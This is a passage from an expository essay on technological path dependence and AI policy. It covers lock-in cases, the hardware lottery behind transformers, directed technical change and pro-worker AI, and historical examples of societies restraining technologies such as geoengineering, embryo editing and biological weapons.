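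Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. With these numbers, if nobody had yet adopted A, a total subsidy of about 90 would make up the difference for B's first twenty adopters. After that, B would attract adopters without a subsidy.

This remedy requires somebody who owns the better technology and can foresee how good it will become. General Electric and Westinghouse did subsidise early reactor buyers, through fixed-price contracts under which the companies covered unexpected costs. But they were promoting the design they already sold, and nobody could be sure which design was best. Reactors therefore look like a case of regrettable lock-in at most.

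Puffert's strongest candidate for avoidable lock-in is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But coal companies owned many of the small wagons, the law protected their rights, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons were replaced quickly once the government nationalised both industries.

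Liebowitz and Margolis would count the difficulty of getting everyone to switch together as a real cost, and they consider it efficient not to switch if that cost exceeds the benefit. This reasoning has a weakness in the case of the wagons, because the cost depended on laws that Parliament could change. Puffert leaves open whether changing the laws earlier would have been worth the effort.

### Disagreements about what a technology is for

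Arthur's model starts with people who already know what they want. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker asked how such preferences form in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), which launched an approach known as the social construction of technology. Their main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. Inventors with different riders in mind tried to solve different problems and produced many different designs.

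The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't consider vibration a problem and mocked the tyre until it began to win races. Each group then had its own reason to want it, and the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres became standard. Before a design settles, groups can disagree about what counts as an improvement, but afterwards the winner tends to look like the obvious goal of all the earlier work. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that this approach focuses on the groups that took part in such disputes and neglects people who had no say.

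AI researchers are having a similar dispute. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most tests compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone, and that researchers usually call a problem solved when the system wins. They argue that this steers developers towards replacing people, and that more tests should measure how much a person can achieve with a system's help. One study they cite found that making a system as accurate as possible on its own could make the team of person and system less effective, because people struggled to predict its behaviour. Tests with human participants are slower and more expensive, which helps to explain why testing systems alone became standard. But replacement has not become the settled use of AI. In figures from Anthropic that Kulveit and colleagues quote, AI assisted a person in 52% of tasks in 2026, up from 47% in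 2025.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) applies similar reasoning to the fit between research ideas and chips. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential training method by the 1980s, but it requires huge numbers of simple calculations, and ordinary processors did these mostly one at a time. Graphics processors, developed for video games, could do many at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

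Capsule networks, an attempt to make image recognition less dependent on viewpoint, fared worse because they needed operations that ran slowly on the same chips. Hooker expects this problem to grow as chips become more specialised, because ideas that don't fit them will cost more to try.

Large language models fit this pattern well. Nearly all of them use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language models, called recurrent networks, processed text one word at a time and left much of a graphics processor idle. In training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once. After its early successes, chipmakers adapted their products to it and programmers wrote software for it. Each new transformer therefore became easier to build, just as each adoption makes a technology more valuable in Arthur's model.

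The transformer won on merit in the sense that it learned more from a given amount of time on the chips available. QWERTY had the same kind of merit on an 1896 Remington typewriter. Their success on those machines doesn't show which designs would have been best on different ones.

### Would scaling have led to similar systems anyway?

Some researchers think the choice of chip made little difference in the long run. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which improve with more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise. On this view, computing power was going to get cheaper, parallel chips were the natural way to supply it, and researchers would have found some large neural network to take advantage of them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI,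 gives this view some support. They found that a transformer's performance depended strongly on its size, data and compute, and only weakly on details such as its depth. But the basic design did matter, because recurrent networks kept up with transformers on the early words of a passage and fell behind on later ones.

Recent rivals have narrowed that gap. Transformers rely on attention, an operation that compares each word with the words before it and takes a lot of computation for long texts. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia's researchers replaced about 92% of the attention layers with layers that keep a running summary. These models roughly matched transformers of similar size and ran up to three times as fast. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) departs further from the usual method with an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in missing words throughout a passage instead of writing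 from left to right. It performed about as well as a standard model of that size.

Some results favour the established technology. The Chinese company MiniMax had used a form of attention that needs less computation in earlier models, but returned to full attention for its M2 model in 2025. Its engineers said that the software for the more efficient form was immature, which suggests lock-in, but also that it did worse on problems with many steps of reasoning, which suggests that full attention was better.

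All these systems are still large neural networks that learn from enormous collections of text, so something similar would probably have emerged even if nobody had invented the transformer. But their designers also built them for the same chips. *Mamba-3* (2026), which develops the running-summary approach, even rearranges its calculations so that less of the chip sits idle while the model writes. Comparing these systems therefore cannot show what researchers would have built for different hardware.

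Lock-in to the transformer itself therefore seems fairly weak, since a developer can replace some of its layers and keep the same chips and data. A method that needed a different kind of chip would face the same problem as Dvorak's keyboard. Few companies would make the chips until someone had shown that the method worked at scale, which would require the chips. A company or government could solve this by paying for both the chips and the large-scale test, much as the US Navy paid to develop light-water reactors.

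## Do incentives change what AI is built to do?

The US Navy paid for the light-water reactor directly, but governments can also shape technology by changing which inventions make money. In the economic theory of directed technical change, invention is an investment, and companies assign their researchers to the work they expect to be most profitable. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that expensive labour would encourage labour-saving inventions, and later economists turned the idea into testable models.

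### What makes one kind of research more profitable

Price and market size matter because an invention earns more if it helps to produce something expensive or has many users. Researchers also build on existing knowledge, so improving an advanced technology often pays better than starting on a neglected one. But price can favor the neglected technology, since what it produces tends to be scarce and therefore expensive.

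Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, used this theory to work out whether a government that wants cleaner industry must intervene for ever. In their model, an economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, and researchers can improve the machines that produce either. Leaving aside the gains that researchers make in the current period, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is:

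Relative profit = (C / D)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

C and D are the productivities of the clean and dirty technologies, and α is the share of machines in production. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between the clean and dirty inputs. If ε is 4, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty input raises the ratio of clean to dirty input used by about 4%.

Suppose α is 1/3 and ε is 4, which makes the exponent 2. If the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, clean research earns only a quarter as much, so every researcher works on the dirty technology and its lead grows. A subsidy that more than quadruples the return on clean research would move them to the clean technology. Once they had raised its productivity to 80% of the dirty level, the subsidy would only need to multiply the return by about 1.6. After the clean technology took the lead, researchers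 would keep working on it without a subsidy, so a temporary policy would have permanently redirected invention.

This works only if ε is greater than 1, so that the two inputs are substitutes. If ε is 0.5, the exponent is negative and improving whichever technology is behind is more profitable, so researchers drift back when the subsidy ends. Even when a temporary subsidy does redirect research, it can stop pollution from growing only if ε is at least 1.5 (with α at 1/3), because otherwise a richer economy keeps using more of the dirty input. The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. Delaying it lets the dirty technology extend its lead, which makes the eventual transition, and the slow growth that comes with it, last longer.

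An early, temporary push towards AI that assists workers could have a lasting effect if such AI is a substitute for AI that replaces them. The two look like substitutes because they often compete for the same customers. But a hospital, for example, might want both software that helps its doctors with diagnosis and software that automates its billing. The more customers need both kinds, the less a temporary push would achieve.

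### Fuel prices and car patents

Cars are a good test of the theory. Fuel prices change differently from country to country, largely because of taxes, and car companies sell in different mixes of countries. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, used these differences to study 3,412 companies and individual inventors. They counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which screens out most trivial ones. They found 6,419 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines.

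They then estimated the fuel price that mattered to each company, based on where it had sought patents before 1986. For a company with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices would get two-thirds of the weight and German prices one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. They tracked how each company's patents changed with its fuel price from 1986 to 2005, after allowing for worldwide trends.

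A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones the following year. Patents for making ordinary engines more efficient, which Aghion and colleagues call "grey", showed no clear change. The theory predicts this because expensive fuel makes efficiency more valuable but also shrinks the market for engines that burn it.

Growing public concern about the climate might have both raised fuel taxes and encouraged clean research. But that concern would probably have raised electricity prices too, and higher electricity prices were associated with fewer clean patents, though this estimate is less certain. The results also depend somewhat on the statistical method. One alternative showed no clear effect on clean patents and an implausibly large fall in dirty ones. Clean research increased relative to dirty research in all the main variants, so the shift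 toward clean research is better established than its size.

A company's past patents also influenced what it invented next. A company with 10% more past dirty patents filed 5.6% more new dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. In a simulation that kept fuel prices at their 2005 level, clean knowledge did not overtake dirty knowledge until well after 2030. A permanent 40% price rise brought the date forward to 2020. When Aghion and colleagues removed the influence of past patents from the simulation, the same price rise achieved much less, because early clean inventions no longer led to later ones. They did not test whether clean research would have stayed ahead if fuel had become cheap again, so the claim that a temporary policy can have permanent effects still rests mainly on theory.

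Public research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents, but they were associated with more patents for efficient engines. Most of the money was for energy efficiency, so the subsidies seem to have produced more of what they funded. A government that defines its target loosely therefore risks promoting a different technology from the one it wants.

The evidence on AI is much weaker. A patent office can tell an electric motor from a piston, but it has no comparable way to separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that the industry puts too much effort into replacement. They acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotal evidence.

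### Which technologies help workers?

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if it is useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn the guard's job within three days.

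The paper sorts technologies into five categories:

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at their current tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: improves existing machines | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
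| Automating: gives workers' tasks to machines | A robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A clip-on blood oxygen meter replaces a laboratory test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
| Task-creating: produces work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

A better tool can leave its users worse off if prices fall enough to outweigh the gain in output. Suppose an electrician installs 10 cables a day at $50 each, and a new tool raises this to 12. If every electrician buys the tool and competition cuts the price to $40, customers pay less, but each electrician's daily revenue falls from $500 to $480.

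New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for expertise that few people have yet and that nobody was already earning a living from. That is why Acemoglu and colleagues consider task creation the only unambiguously pro-worker category. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940. But the people who lost work to machines often did not get the new jobs. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that required more education.

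The word "unambiguously" also depends partly on what counts as new work. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, including new occupations such as warehouse picker, and most of these jobs paid poorly. The paper treats them as closer to "more work" than to "new work" because people could learn them quickly. So new tasks reliably help workers only when they require scarce expertise, and it may not be clear whether they do until long after the technology is invented.

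### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The United States has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians, with a median salary of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline could buy for these workers.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a worker's helmet to guide each step of a repair. Someone with no certificate can follow its instructions, so the airline no longer needs to pay for a mechanic's training. Wages fall even if the airline hires more people. Passengers may get cheaper tickets, and people who could not have become mechanics may get better jobs than they had.

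The AMT Assistant requires a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs, notes and diagnostic data. It recommends tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and provides practice cases. Mechanics can then solve rare faults that they couldn't before, which makes their training more valuable. But novices can also do jobs that once required a veteran, so experienced mechanics face more competition. The tool therefore creates tasks and levels expertise, and its effect on a veteran's pay depends on which effect is larger.

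AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and almost nobody does it yet, so the newcomers don't take anyone's job. This makes Liftoff the clearest case of a pro-worker tool, though it could stop being one. Once those mechanics are established, a second version that trains their successors faster would threaten their wages. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this but say it worries them less, because few people welcome competition in practice.

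### Why might companies choose too much automation?

A company that wants the highest profit should buy whichever tool adds most to it, so the case for intervention depends on showing that this leads to bad choices. The clearest reason it might is that some workers earn a premium, meaning more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a company's output is worth $100 million and it pays its workers $60 million, including a $20 million premium, which leaves a profit of $40 million. A machine that reduces output to $95 million but cuts total costs to $45 million raises profit to $50 million. Shareholders gain $10 million, although the company produces less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn such premiums. Managers in conflict with a union may also prefer machines because they weaken the union's bargaining position.

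AI developers respond to what these customers want, and the largest developers have built their businesses around selling automation software. Start-ups do the same because they hope to sell to the large companies or be bought by them. Many researchers also see artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that exceed all human abilities, as the field's highest goal, which draws effort away from tools that depend on people. The US tax code also encourages automation by taxing companies more heavily for hiring workers than for investing in algorithms that automate their work.

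Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions. The most powerful is probably public spending on health care and education, because it would change the size of the market. Government insurance paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and the public pays for 92% of primary and secondary education. Public buyers could ask for tools that help nurses and teachers do more. A 2009 law set a precedent by using payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. The share of US hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade. This shows that incentives can spread a technology quickly, but not that they change what researchers invent.

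To support this spending, the paper also proposes more AI expertise inside government, research grants for systems that work well with people, and prize competitions in place of contracts with fixed specifications. It recommends taxing labour and equipment more equally, enforcing antitrust law against dominant AI companies, and giving workers a say in how employers use AI. Its last two proposals are legal protection for people whose work companies use to train AI, and looser licensing rules, so that a nurse with better tools could take on some of a doctor's tasks. The licensing proposal mostly promotes expertise-levelling, which the paper calls a mixed blessing for workers.

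The general aim has wide support among economists. On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's digital economy lab published a four-sentence letter, *We Must Act Now*. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter says AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It asks leaders to build incentives and institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

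The letter names no policies and doesn't explain how to recognise AI that complements people. Its organisers acknowledge how much they don't know. One of them, Anton Korinek, said "We are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026). The signers include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are developing systems that could replace many workers. Such broad agreement is possible partly because the letter leaves the difficult choices open.

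### Can anyone tell which AI to encourage?

The paper's examples show how hard these choices are. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and uses computer vision to check the results. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little technologically. They call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker, because its designers want to give cleaners more independence, while Flex appears to serve central control. They admit that employers might eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion as Amazon uses Flex. A subsidy for the assistant could then pay for surveillance.

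They reply that pro-worker AI is a way of using technology rather than a separate kind of technology. This is reasonable, but it limits how far the evidence from cars applies. Better batteries do little for petrol engines, so clean research can build up a lead. But a better general-purpose AI model improves both tools that assist workers and tools that automate their work. In terms of the 2012 model, C and D rise together, so a temporary subsidy creates no lasting advantage. Any lasting lead would have to come from what developers build around the AI model, such as records of how experts work, interfaces that suit those experts, and customers who have learned to use the interfaces.

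In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans says he thinks the definition is confused. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same abilities can reduce its value. Universal schooling removed the premium people once earned for being able to read, but nobody calls schooling bad for workers. Gans points out that an AI teaching assistant, one of the paper's favoured examples, might let less skilled people teach, which would make it a levelling technology. He concludes that a technology's effects are too hard to predict, and that policy should begin with something the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution.

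His literacy example shows a problem with using the value of expertise to measure workers' welfare, since a policy could raise that value by keeping people untrained. He is less convincing when he says that none of the nine policies has an obvious link to a market failure. Equal taxation would correct a bias that the paper identifies, and antitrust enforcement addresses the dominance of a few developers. The link is much weaker for looser licensing or more government expertise.

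*The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) gives another reason why officials would struggle to list approved tools. In the paper's model, workers use an AI tool if it adds more to their output than they lose by spending time supervising it. This depends on the worker's skills and the job. A legal research tool may be valuable to a lawyer who drafts quickly but researches slowly, and useless to a colleague with the opposite strengths. When a tool is close to being worthwhile, a small improvement can spread it to many more kinds of work, so a correct list could soon be out of date.

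Officials could avoid some of these difficulties by judging tools by their results instead of their designs. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a study of a Chinese delivery platform that in 2024 added a chatbot to let couriers with hearing impairments communicate with customers by phone. These couriers had received lower customer ratings than their colleagues, but the chatbot closed that gap and they went on to outperform them. A health service could run similar trials and buy the tools that help its nurses most, without first categorizing them. It would need to track pay and employment as well as performance, because better results for one group of couriers, for example, may mean fewer orders for another.

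Equal taxation doesn't require a list of tools either, but it would make all software and equipment more expensive relative to labour, including the tools that help workers most.

### If AI could do every task

The pro-worker strategy depends on people still having expertise for AI to complement. AI would have little to complement if it could do every task better and more cheaply than a person. New tasks wouldn't solve this, because AI could do those too.

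Acemoglu and colleagues answer that AGI is probably distant and that it would be foolish to plan as though it were certain. They also expect AI to be more valuable as an assistant than as a replacement in most expert work, because it makes unpredictable mistakes. A robot surgeon must work almost perfectly, whereas a stethoscope is useful to a doctor even if it sometimes misses a problem.

The first part of this answer is stronger, because a policy that helps if AGI is decades away may be worth having even if AGI might come sooner. The second part, the argument from reliability, weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes, and the paper dates from February 2026. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, although people still review it. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu, long a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, says recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption.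 Acemoglu still argues for changing AI's direction in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026).

How much workers benefit from new tasks depends on how long those tasks remain human work. The term "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. People had sixteen years to acquire the expertise and earn a living from it. If AI could learn a new occupation within a year or two after it appeared, few workers would have time to benefit.

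Incentives also take time to work. In the car simulation, clean knowledge took fifteen years to catch up after a 40% rise in fuel prices, and even electronic health records took most of a decade to reach nearly every hospital. If AI can do most expert work within five years, taxes and subsidies of this kind would probably change its direction too slowly to protect many of today's jobs.

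## Have societies held back technologies they had strong reasons to build?

Taxes and subsidies change what is profitable. It is harder to get people to give up a technology that already offers them a large benefit, and anyone who thinks AI's path is fixed will doubt that this ever happens. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has looked for cases where people did so in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that gives up a profitable experiment because it would be unethical qualifies, but one that drops a product because customers might sue does not.

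*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of studies by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, examines three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

### Three temptations

Spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere would reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger estimates that this form of geoengineering would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has tried it. Until 2006, even writing about it was taboo, and researchers published only one or two papers a year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers have tried to run two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither went ahead, mainly because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering and environmental groups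 campaigned against the tests. Governments won't use the technology without evidence that it is safe, which can only come from experiments.

No single country would receive all the trillions of dollars in benefits from solar geoengineering, so the global total overstates each country's incentive to deploy it. Heninger puts the net gain to a large country at about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. Some people also doubt the global benefit is so large. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies, and questions whether even research is wise. The restraint is also incomplete. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our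 Planet's Thermostat*, though in amounts far too small to cool the planet.

Countries have made opposite choices about nuclear energy. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last plant by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in a referendum soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The United States never banned reactors, but its regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

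AI Impacts estimates that under different rules, American nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of the country's supply, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths.

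The financial estimate depends on why reactors became so expensive. Speakers at an event held by AEI, a free-market think tank, said America had raised its own costs by treating each reactor as a unique project. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) blames delays and cost overruns, but also persistent problems with safety and waste. If reactors would have been a poor investment under any reasonable rules, companies had little reason to build them. That may be changing, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that technology companies that need electricity are now forming partnerships with reactor start-ups.

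The third case is the challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then expose them to the disease, instead of waiting for them to catch it naturally. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in one, but none took place until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have made vaccines available two months sooner. Heninger uses an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, which makes those two months worth $0.8–1.8 trillion.

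This calculation assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. But Heninger reports that preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, and 8 at the fastest. Even at that pace, a team that started in March 2020 would have been ready in November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. So challenge trials could have saved two months only if researchers had prepared before the pandemic or skipped steps that protect volunteers.

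### Why people held back

Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, drew out the project's lessons in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He thinks social norms are most powerful when enforceable rules support them. If Pfizer had infected volunteers without permission, it would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. It also helps if the people who judge safety don't share in the profits. The ethics committees that review American medical research are blamed when they approve a harmful study but get little credit when they approve a useful one, so they have strong reason to be cautious.

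Scientists have the most influence while a field is young. The taboo on geoengineering worked because the people who might have studied it were few and cared what their colleagues thought. Limits on using a technology can also slow its development. American reactors got cheaper as engineers gained experience until around 1970, and high costs then discouraged further building. This is the reverse of Arthur's model, where each adoption makes the next more attractive.

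Restraint is not necessarily wise. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors. Heninger cites a study which found that closing half of them added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone in a position to act in the three cases was really tempted. Much of the value of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't sell. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions of dollars more by releasing a vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly.

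### Technologies that nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers a wider range of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Nobody built the bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

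Many of these people held back for reasons unrelated to protecting others. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas finds that moral concerns, treaty commitments or public pressure were decisive in only a few cases.

He also argues that restraint is easy to overlook because people remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they rejected. When a government abandons a project, people tend to assume afterwards that it would never have worked. They are sometimes right, as perhaps with Teller's bomb, since it is hard to think of a target that would have required it.

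### Editing human embryos

Editing the genes of a very early embryo can alter every cell of the person it becomes, including eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* says almost everyone agreed not to do this. A survey of 39 countries cited in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* found that 25 banned the practice by law. Another four, including China, relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce. The rule was easy to keep for decades because nobody had a practical way to break it. That changed in the early 2010s with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point.

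In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly used CRISPR to try to make embryos immune to HIV, and that twins had been born. A third child was born later. Scientists condemned the experiment, and He Jiankui served three years in prison for illegal medical practices, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025). China then changed its law (Foong, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025). It had been one of the four countries that relied on guidelines, but a single case can't show that a law would have prevented the breach.

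Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, but few people have had much reason to. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only if every embryo was certain to inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an analysis of 19 disorders which found that fewer than a dozen American births a year probably meet this condition. Sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, may have thousands of such couples.

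The method is also unreliable. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can safely test only a few before starting a pregnancy. The larger market would probably be for enhancement. Max Berry, co-founder of a biotechnology company, told a 2025 meeting that most people in the room wanted a smarter baby, though experts doubt that editing could do much for a trait as complex as intelligence.

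Restraint on editing human embryos is now weakening. The start-up Preventive has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025), and is looking at places abroad to do its research. These may include the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, a reporter told KQED. In 2026 a team at Columbia University edited embryos with a more precise method, without starting a pregnancy. The researcher Alexis Komor said the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). In 2025, three gene-therapy organisations had called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*).

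### The secret Soviet weapons programme

Governments made a more formal promise about biological weapons, and the Soviet Union broke it on a far larger scale. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer.

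The convention had no system of inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the programme's size only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

It is not clear what the Soviet Union gained from its biological weapons. It already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to aim and slow to act. But the programme's leaders had little reason to expect to get caught, and some of its scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. He Jiankui, by contrast, wanted scientific fame, which he could get only by revealing what he had done. The convention still had some effect, since most countries have never built biological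 weapons and no government now openly claims a right to them.

| Technology | What people limited | Who could defect | How visible defection would be | Gain to the defector | Form of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Outdoor experiments and use | Any large country | Obvious at a scale that cools the planet | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Delay |
| Nuclear power | Building and running reactors | Governments and power companies | Obvious early in construction | Disputed, perhaps $16 billion a year across the United States | Ban in Italy, phase-out in Germany, rising cost in the United States |
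| Challenge trials | Deliberate infection of volunteers | Drug companies and research hospitals | High, because regulators examine the results | Perhaps billions of dollars for a vaccine maker | Delay |
| Heritable genome editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | A skilled team with access to a fertility clinic | Low until someone announces a birth | Small for preventing disease, unknown for enhancement | Ban in most countries surveyed |
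| Biological weapons | Development, production and stockpiling | Any country with a biotechnology industry | Low without inspections | Uncertain military advantage | Ban |

The worst failure of restraint came where violations were easy to hide, even though the benefits were doubtful. Nuclear power offered larger and more certain benefits, but nobody can secretly build a reactor near a European city.

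### Would AI be harder to hold back?

These cases disprove the claim that people always build whatever would benefit them. They don't show how often people refrain, because AI Impacts and Maas went looking for examples of restraint. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions has the same flaw. To estimate how often people refrain, we would also need to know how many technologies were tempting in total, and nobody has counted them. Some apparent cases may not be restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships among the candidates that nobody has yet investigated for the project, but airships may simply have been outcompeted by aeroplanes.

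AI differs from the technologies in the table in ways that make restraint less likely. Korzekwa expects companies to be able to keep more of its value. By April 2023, Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, more than 300 times what Preventive has raised to edit embryos. Maas thinks restraint is easier when a technology takes a long time to develop and earns nothing along the way, but AI companies sell each generation of models while they work on the next. AI also has obvious military uses, and military–economic adaptationism predicts that restraint will fail when states are rivals. It is too late for a taboo like the one on geoengineering research, because so many people have already built careers in AI.

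A limit on AI might also have to work better than these limits did. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a limit that nearly everyone obeyed could still fail. By contrast, two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that stops most of them avoids most of the danger. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the rule against heritable editing remained in place afterward. Restricting what companies sell may not be enough either, since they can improve a model by using it internally, whereas reactor builders had no comparable way to gain experience without building reactors.

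The best reason to expect more success in restraining AI is that training a frontier model takes scarce chips and large data centres, whereas a small team can edit an embryo and a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Korzekwa thinks the lessons of nuclear power will carry over better if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. But he warns that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need a way to verify what the chips were doing. The advantage of needing scarce equipment will also shrink as computing gets cheaper.

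## How fast should AI development go?

AI may be easier to hold back than biological weapons because it depends on scarce chips, but that doesn't mean it should be held back. People who agree that the pace is open to choice still disagree about whether it is worse to delay whatever good AI would do or to have less time to make it safe. Their proposals range from an indefinite ban to building superintelligence as soon as possible.

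### The case for a halt

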